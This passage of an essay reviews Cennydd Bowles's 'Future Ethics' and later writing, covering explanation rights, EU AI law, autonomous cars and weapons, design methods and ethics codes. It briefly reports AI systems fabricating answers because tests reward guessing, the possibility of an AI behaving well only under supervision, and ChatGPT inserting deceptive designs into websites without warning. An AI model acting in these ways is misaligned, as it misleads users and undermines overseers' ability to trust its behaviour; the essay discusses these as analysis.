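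Banning opaque systems could also lead to worse decisions if the most accurate system is the hardest to explain. If an opaque system got 1,000 of 10,000 loan decisions wrong and an explainable one got 1,500 wrong, the explainable system would leave fewer wrong decisions only if people used its explanations to overturn more than 500 of its errors. Appeals could correct only wrongful refusals, because nobody appeals against a loan that they should never have been given.

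In predicting crime, little accuracy may be lost. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. The objection is stronger in medicine, where a complex system may detect disease that a simpler one would miss. Bowles's 2023 version of the rule covers "lives and livelihoods", so it would apply there too, though a patient might reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one that is better explained.

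European Union law goes part of the way towards his rule. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions that machines make alone, and a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company might meet its duty to explain the decision by showing how different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

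The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of how a "high-risk" system contributed to a significant decision. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some work in policing and the courts, though the list doesn't mention private renting. But in 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes only delay the problem. Because of the postponement, a rejected applicant in late 2026 has a firmer claim under the data protection regulation than under the AI Act. Bowles would ban opaque systems from these decisions,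 but neither law does.

### Cars, weapons and jobs

The later chapters turn to machines that act with less supervision. A section of the fifth is called "The trolley problem is a red herring". In the self-driving version of this thought experiment, a car must hit one person or another, and its programmers have to decide in advance which. Lloyd writes in his review that the real decision should almost always be to slam on the brakes. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) quotes an engineer on Google's self-driving cars who said the same. His team had never had to choose between hitting a pushchair and hitting a grandmother, and he thought a car in that position would usually have made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier.

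Braking is a good answer to the emergency, but ordinary driving still involves deciding who bears a risk. A car that gives a cyclist an extra half-metre moves closer to oncoming traffic, shifting a little danger from the cyclist to its own passengers. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the fixation on trolleys hides design choices that matter far more. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes a Stanford researcher's proposal that automated cars follow the social contract that already governs human drivers. Programmers would then not have to invent their own morality, but cyclists may think the existing contract treats them poorly.

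The sixth chapter covers autonomous war and the kind of moral disobedience technology workers have shown in protests over military contracts. In 2023 Bowles asked whether a human should always be in charge of life-and-death decisions, and said the question deserved democratic debate. His rule about explanations is little help here, because its purpose is to let people contest decisions, and someone killed by a weapon cannot appeal. Any protection has to come before the weapon fires. That favours human control, but a person with two seconds to approve a machine's choice of target may not have much control.

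*Future Ethics* asks whether this wave of automation is different from earlier ones, and how to counter the inequality it might cause. Bowles had become more definite by 2025, when he wrote in "On AI maximalism", a post on his website, that the threat of job losses was "real and looming" and that no government was ready for it. He was reacting to the enthusiasm of the British government, which he thought "shockingly credulous" for expecting AI to double productivity in five years. He described a paternalistic politics in which leaders press ahead with a technology that most of the public fears. If people lose work without seeing their lives improve in other ways, he expects mass protests that could bring the far right, or possibly the left, to power.

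These two views are in some tension. If AI raises productivity much less than ministers hope, it may also replace fewer workers. The views are compatible if companies cut jobs because they expect more of AI than it delivers, or if AI takes over particular occupations without raising overall productivity much. Bowles doesn't say which he has in mind, and he called the post rushed and speculative.

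### Machine minds and distant risks

The eighth chapter also asks how people should treat machines. Bowles returned to this question in his 2023 essay *Should we be polite to chatbots?*, where he reasons that an insult could hurt a chatbot's feelings only if the chatbot were sentient and understood the insult. He thought chatbots at the time met neither condition and described them as "highly sophisticated autocomplete systems". That description fits later systems much less well, since they carry out long tasks by themselves, but greater ability doesn't show that a machine can feel anything. Bowles accepts that nobody may ever know for certain whether a machine is sentient, and that its sentience might look so unlike an animal's that people would miss it.

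He recommends politeness anyway, mostly for the sake of humans. A person may be working behind the chatbot, and children copy how adults speak. He also borrows Kant's argument that cruelty to animals hardens people towards each other. In 2013 the researcher Kate Darling asked conference attendees to torture and dismember robot dinosaurs, and most refused, although they knew the toys could not suffer. This shows that people dislike simulated cruelty, but not that getting used to it makes them crueller to other people, which the Kantian argument depends on.

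The chapter ends with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In a 2018 interview Bowles called such distant risks legitimate but worried that they could crowd out attention to harms that were already happening. He had no firmer view in 2024, when people at Elon asked him whether AI was an existential threat and he was surprised to find himself "prevaricating". His worry was reasonable in 2018, when biased algorithms were already affecting people and superintelligence was hypothetical. But work on one problem can help with the other, because a company that can't get a chatbot to admit ignorance is poorly placed to control something much more capable.

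### Fabrication and company priorities

Bowles objects to the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements because it suggests harmless absent-mindedness, and he prefers "fabrication". In a 2025 post he granted that some fabrication results from how the systems work, since they produce probable text and fill gaps with plausible inventions. But he also blamed their makers, who in his view chose plausibility over accuracy because impressive products attract investment. He said companies could have built systems that made their limits clear.

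Later research supports that last claim. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that fabrication is avoidable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

Their explanation of why models guess anyway is more mundane than Bowles's. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who train for high scores will produce models that guess, even if no one has weighed accuracy against the share price. Bowles could answer that choosing which scores to pursue is itself a decision about values. This seems right, but it makes the fault closer to negligence than to a deliberate trade-off.

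A model that guesses on a smaller share of the questions it can't answer can still give as many false answers as one that guesses on a larger share. If every guess is wrong, a model that can correctly answer 80 questions out of 100 and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 false answers, as does a model that can correctly answer only 50 and guesses on a fifth of the rest.

### Teaching machines right from wrong

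In *Teaching machines right from wrong*, written in late 2023, Bowles considers three ways to teach machines values such as honesty and finds each inadequate.

Rules are the most obvious approach. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A robot that must break someone's arm to pull them from a burning car would violate the laws whether it acted or not. Adding exceptions only creates new gaps, which is why human societies need thousands of laws and judges to interpret them.

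Broader principles, such as maximising happiness or always helping the worst-off, cover more situations. But ethicists disagree about which principle is correct, so building in any one of them looks arbitrary. Developers could instead let a machine learn from human behaviour, but it would also learn to lie, cheat and steal as humans do, which is another form of algorithmic bias.

Bowles's ideal is closer to raising a child. Developers would give an AI some basic principles and supervise it closely while it practised on everyday questions, such as whether to wear pyjamas to a funeral or mow the lawn at 3am. As it did well, they would gradually let it make more important decisions, and they would correct its mistakes. The main weakness is that success in easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. An AI that has learned not to mow at night may still ration hospital beds badly, and one that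 behaves well under supervision may behave differently without it. Parents face both problems too, but they can rely on a child sharing much of their nature.

Bowles didn't expect developers to follow this plan. He predicted that commercial pressure would lead companies to use AI for serious decisions well before such training was complete, leaving them to learn by trial and error.

Two leading developers had meanwhile committed to limits on training or releasing their models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) barred the company from releasing a model that it still rated as high risk after adding safeguards.

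These promises are only weak evidence against Bowles's prediction, because the companies wrote the rules themselves and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, which is the kind of commercial pressure he had in mind. The policies also concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and don't require a model to have learned right from wrong. Earlier in 2023, in *Artificial intelligence*, Bowles had already described AI influencing decisions about medical resources, loans and jobs. The sequence he feared, in which AI is deployed first and taught morality later, was under way before he made the prediction.

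## The book's design methods and how practitioners received them

Bowles's design methods are meant to get a team arguing about a product's harms before release. In his 2019 talk, he matched them to the stages of a project, from defining the problem to testing the result. His longest example, a Dutch project on charging electric cars, illustrated only one of the methods. The examples below that apply the other methods to car charging are extensions of his ideas.

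The project started from a shortage of local grid capacity. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tensions in transparent urban AI* that a country may generate enough electricity for its cars while the local grid can't carry it all at once. "Smart" charging software handles this by charging some cars more slowly at busy times, so somebody has to decide which cars wait.

### People who never signed up

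In business textbooks, the stakeholders a team should list are usually the people who can affect the project, such as colleagues, partners and regulators. Bowles adds the people the project can affect, so the team has to consider their interests too. To find them, the team starts with a description of the service and asks whom it might harm.

User-centred design starts from the needs of the people who use a product, and Bowles calls it "individualistic and narrow". He blames it for the harm that products such as Airbnb do to other people. He thinks Airbnb serves hosts and guests very well, but someone who lives beside a holiday let gets new neighbours every few days, the noise of suitcases on the cobbles at 4am and, eventually, a higher rent. Bowles wants designers to study society's needs as well. At Facebook, he suggests, those needs might even include democracy and the freedom of the press.

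The criticism is fair, but a better list would only partly solve Airbnb's problem. Even if Airbnb's designers had interviewed the neighbours and learned all this, the company would still have earned its money from bookings, and neighbours have no accounts to close in protest. The list also doesn't show how to weigh a visitor's cheap weekend against a resident's rent.

The obvious stakeholders in the charging project are drivers, the grid operator and the council. Bowles's question adds people who will never use the charging point, such as residents who lose a parking space to it.

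The climate chapter of *Future Ethics* further widens the group of people technologists should consider, since emissions affect people who have never heard of the product. In a 2022 podcast interview, Mind the Product's *Spotify, crypto, and ethics*, Bowles said technologists' responsibilities extend to other animals and the planet. He also said that data centres cause about 2% of global emissions, as much as aviation. That figure was probably too high, since the International Energy Agency put data centres and data networks together at about 0.9% of energy-related emissions in 2020.

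Including the planet can call the whole project into question. Alfrink and colleagues note that electric cars may perpetuate car culture, and that managing demand for power distracts from asking why people need so much of it. A team hired to design a charging point is unlikely to recommend public transport instead. The magazine Offscreen introduced its profile of Bowles with a similar worry, that designers go wrong when they try to solve the problems design has caused with more design. His own methods are open to this objection because most assume the team will build something.

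### Planning for the wrong sort of user

Designers often write personas, which are short profiles of imaginary users and their goals. A persona non grata is a profile of someone the team wants to fail, such as a harasser or a hacker. The team writes down what this person wants from the service, then looks for ways to make it harder to get. Bowles spoke of "what I call a persona non grata", but the software engineering researcher Jane Cleland-Huang had already used the term in work on security requirements, in *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?* (2014).

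Suppose doctors get priority at the charging point. One persona non grata would be a driver who borrows his sister's medical card to jump the queue. The team might tie each card to one car, but a doctor in a hired car would then lose her priority, so the exercise gives the team a specific trade-off to discuss.

Looking for malicious users is much less useful when nobody means any harm. Neighbours of Airbnb rentals suffered mainly from ordinary guests using the service as intended, and a team using this method could easily have overlooked those neighbours.

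### A charging station built to start arguments

Bowles recommends that teams generating ideas build a "provocatype", a prototype meant to provoke discussion of a possible future. The team starts with assumptions about that future and builds an object that people can try out and argue over. Bowles says he borrowed the approach from speculative design. The Danish researcher Preben Mogensen had also proposed "provotypes", or provocative prototypes, in 1992.

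Marcel Schouwenaar and Harm van Beek, of the Dutch agency The Incredible Machine, built the charging station that Bowles uses as his example. The grid operator Alliander and the research centre ElaadNL commissioned the study in 2016. According to ElaadNL's *Transparent Charging Station*, the partners wanted drivers to see how software divides the power and to judge whether the division is fair.

Schouwenaar told the design organisation Superbloom that the designers began by spending weeks on ways for drivers to express urgency or vote on priorities. They then decided that people first needed to understand how an algorithm was making the choice.

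The finished station is about two metres tall. A driver plugs in a cable, taps an identity card on a reader and turns knobs to ask for a quick top-up or a full charge. The software uses what the designers called "stress" (how much power the driver needs, and how soon) and "privilege" (the status on the card). A display then shows the next four hours as coloured blocks, with the present at the bottom. Each colour represents a car, so drivers can see who is ahead of them in the queue. Because a new arrival can upset the plan, the station also records what happened, and a driver who feels cheated can film the replay as evidence for a complaint.

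The cards make the station provocative. A doctor's card gives top priority and warns that unauthorised use is punishable, while a probation card gives low priority and caps the amount of energy. CLICKNL's *Transparant Charging Station* (2019) reports that visitors to museums and fairs could also get a diplomat's or a criminal's card. The designers deliberately displayed everyone's personal data to make people ask where the limit should be.

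To see how the cards work, suppose, with invented numbers, that the station can supply 40 kilowatt-hours over four hours and three drivers want 20 each. Equal shares would give each driver 13.3. If the doctor takes her full 20 and the person on probation is limited to 5, the third driver, who has an ordinary card, receives 15. That is more than an equal share, so he has little reason to complain about the probation card. A system like this could be popular with most drivers and still treat a few badly.

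Schouwenaar didn't expect anyone to build the station in that form. He told Superbloom that it had prompted several research projects and that three cities were ready to make transparent charging systems. This is reasonable evidence that the station started conversations, though it comes from the designer.

Alfrink and colleagues then helped to test a more practical version. They attached a tablet to a cardboard replica of an Amsterdam charging point, and the tablet listed the rules that affected charging speed. They took the replica to a fast-charging site and asked nine drivers to use it.

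The drivers mostly didn't care that software was making decisions, and many found the explanations a burden. "I just want to charge," one said. Several mistook the rules for options and tried to change them. The nine drivers, none of whom drove a shared car, objected most strongly to the rule that gave shared cars priority. One, from an affluent part of Amsterdam where "we all have a Tesla", felt punished by it.

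The nine drivers in the study could see the rules but could not change them. Nine drivers are too few to represent Amsterdam, but the result should worry anyone who relies on transparency, including Bowles, who wants designers to make hidden data flows visible. The study also shows how hard it is to include a wider range of stakeholders in practice, because the researchers recruited only people who had come to charge an electric car.

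### Dissenters and testers

Once the team has a design to criticise, one member becomes the designated dissenter and challenges the design's assumptions. Bowles credits the idea to Eric Meyer and Sara Wachter-Boettcher's book *Design for Real Life*. If a form asks for marital status, the dissenter might play someone in the middle of a bitter divorce and demand to know why the company needs to ask. The team should end up with a list of assumptions that it must defend or drop. Bowles would rotate the role, because colleagues soon learn to work around a permanent dissenter and the dissenter is unlikely to enjoy the job much.

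At the charging point, the dissenter might play a care worker on probation who drives between patients at night. The energy cap would stop her from working, and the doctor's card wouldn't help her patients. But designers can play only the people they can imagine, so Bowles also wants diverse teams and testing with people from vulnerable groups, who have real reasons to object. He would invite activists into the studio before release, and show participants the provocatypes as well as the nearly finished product. He also recommends statistical checks for bias, but they can't replace these conversations.

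Testing with vulnerable people is probably the most useful of these methods, because a team can learn something from it that none of its members knew. It is also the slowest and most expensive. The participants can only advise, so a company may hear that the probation card is cruel and introduce it anyway.

### Oaths, ethicists and money

The ninth chapter of *Future Ethics* is about organisations, which decide whether anybody acts on such advice. Bowles doubts that a Hippocratic oath for technologists, a popular proposal, would achieve much, and an experiment also published in 2018 gives his view some support.

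In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, affects developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told 34 of the students and 56 of the professionals that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most based on dilemmas developers had described online.

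The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and cut a car's pollution only during them. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 (38%) of the 56 who hadn't.

The experiment is a good reason to doubt that publishing a code changes much by itself, but it doesn't prove that codes are useless. With groups this small, the result for the cheating software is compatible with anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, which may already have had some of the effect of a code. Reading a code in a questionnaire is also very different from swearing an oath that a professional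 body can enforce by ending someone's career.

Another of the study's results fits Bowles's way of teaching. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Those 19 may already have been more interested in ethics, but McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their choices resemble notorious cases might work better than a code of ethics.

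Bowles also doubts that a company should rely on a single in-house ethicist. His reason for rotating the dissenter applies here too, since colleagues can avoid one ethicist as easily as a teammate who always dissents. In his consulting, he tries to leave behind a group that can continue the work without him. When he helped the animal charity RSPCA review an AI project in early 2025, he hoped to form such a group because "good intentions don't scale" without policies and processes.

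Managers usually want to know what ethical design will earn. Bowles makes a financial case to clients, covering risks, revenue and costs, but in a 2025 post he warned against relying on that case alone. If a team justifies clear cancellation terms by saying they will save £1 million in complaints, it has no answer when a colleague shows that a deceptive version would bring in £3 million, because it has already accepted money as the deciding factor. Bowles would also appeal to the organisation's purpose and to people's sense of personal duty. He finds that middle and senior managers often resist these arguments, and that top leaders resist them less.

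Bowles offered a more practical safeguard in the Mind the Product interview. A company that won't give up its main target should pair it with a second measure that worsens when staff chase the first too hard. A games company could track revenue per player alongside its app store rating, which would fall if players felt cheated. The idea is sensible, but app store ratings come from customers, so Airbnb could follow the same advice and still miss the effects of its rentals on neighbours.

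### Refusing together

Bowles puts more faith in employees who act together. His main example is the protest at Google over Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to analyse drone footage with AI. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against the company's involvement and some resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Bowles later described this protest as a walkout, but the Google walkout took place that November, over the company's handling of sexual harassment.

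Bowles argues that technology workers are expensive and hard to replace, and that nothing gets built if they stop working. They can also talk to journalists. Project Maven shows that pressure from workers can end a particular contract. Its longer-term effect is less clear, because in February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

The argument also depends on the job market. Bowles said in 2022 that workers had the upper hand, but by 2025 he was writing about "a wounding tech crash". An employee who fears redundancy has less power to refuse. Bowles has always accepted that not everyone can take the risk, and he asks people who are secure and respected at work to go first.

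### What readers made of the book

Practitioners mostly liked *Future Ethics*. The web designer Brad Frost recommended it to anyone who works on digital products and wanted a few million copies "crop-dusted over Silicon Valley". He approvingly quoted Bowles's remark that ethical theories are lenses more than tools, and that nobody can "simply crank the handle" for an answer. Lloyd, the friend who had read the drafts, called the book valuable and necessary but found that the theories often raise more questions than they answer. In UXPA Magazine, Bryson called it provocative and terrifying, and the magazine listed it as a good reference for methods.

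Some of the praise came from people close to the author. The first review on Goodreads is by his wife, who discloses the relationship and warns readers that they will miss their train stop. The Deceptive Patterns website, which says many people consider the book a "must read", belongs to Harry Brignull, who later worked with Bowles on the browser studies.

A few friends can't account for the overall score, however. By late 2025, 272 Goodreads users had rated Bowles's book, with an average of about 4.3, and 233 of them (86%) had given it four or five stars. These users chose to read a book on technology ethics and then to rate it, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a sceptical product manager would receive it.

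Less enthusiastic readers disagreed about the book's faults. Some found it dense and dry, while others thought it rushed through the moral theories or left out relational ethics, which starts from people's ties to one another. A Czech reader thought the pages on global warming offered nothing new and disliked the idea of ethics committees in technology firms. The most important complaint, given the book's practical aim, came from a reader who liked it but still didn't feel "very equipped to put it into practice".

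A reader on the site Bookrastinating, who gave the book two stars, made a similar complaint. They found plenty of new examples but no new ideas, and thought the ninth chapter gave developers only generic guidance. One Goodreads reviewer considered the same chapter the best in the book. Both reactions make sense, because its advice on leadership may help someone who runs a team, but a programmer who wants to know what to do differently at work will get more from the methods in the earlier chapters.

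### Translation, teaching and later use

The book has since appeared in Spanish as *La Ética del Futuro*, translated by Silvia Calvet and Gaby Prado. Bowles also brought his ideas to companies through training workshops. *Future Ethics with Cennydd Bowles* (Byford and Bowles, 2019) lists the Financial Times, Orange and Capital One among the workshop clients.

Bowles had more time to see whether people could learn ethical reasoning when he taught a course at Elon University in 2024. The course began with case histories, including the Ford Pinto and Ring doorbells, and ended with ways of anticipating harm. In one assignment, he posed as a product lead at Meta and proposed a dating feature that would use AI to infer who was attracted to whom. The students responded as the company's ethics committee. For their final projects, they recommended changes to a real app and defended them against objections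 such as "Isn't complying with regulation enough?"

Most of the students improved, and one student's marks rose from 2 to 9 out of 10 in six weeks. This suggests that people can learn to argue better about ethics, at least when they have a committed teacher and the proposal has some obvious pitfalls. The marks don't measure how the students will behave when a real product lead has a deadline.

Shruthi Chivukula and Colin Gray's reference work *Universal Methods of Ethical Design* (2025) collects 100 methods, principles and frameworks, including, Bowles says, "a couple of my ideas". He called it by far the best place to find such tools, but added that tools aren't enough without policies and some brave conversations.

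None of this is evidence that the methods prevent harm. To find out, researchers could give similar projects to several teams, have only some of them use the methods, and count the problems that emerge after release. The charging study came closest to testing a method in use, but it recorded drivers' reactions to a screen rather than harm.

### Leaving design

In January 2025, Bowles predicted that anticipating harm would "fall from fashion" as companies rushed into AI, and that people like him would do more of their work after the damage was done. That November, he announced that he was leaving digital design. In *Exit Interview #2* (2025), he attributed his decision to disillusionment rather than burnout, and accused the profession of serving "the false gods of metrics and efficiency".

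He now plans to study deception and morality in AI, including what happens when software does the designing. *ChatGPT Implements Unsolicited Deceptive Designs in Generated Websites Without Warning* (2024) reports that when participants asked the chatbot for web pages in neutral terms, it included deceptive patterns and gave only one disclaimer in the whole study. The participants were satisfied with the pages or surprised at how well the chatbot had done.

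Bowles's methods rely on a team that meets, argues and can change its mind. They are hard to apply when a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for a sales page and publishes the result, because there is no critique session where someone could object.
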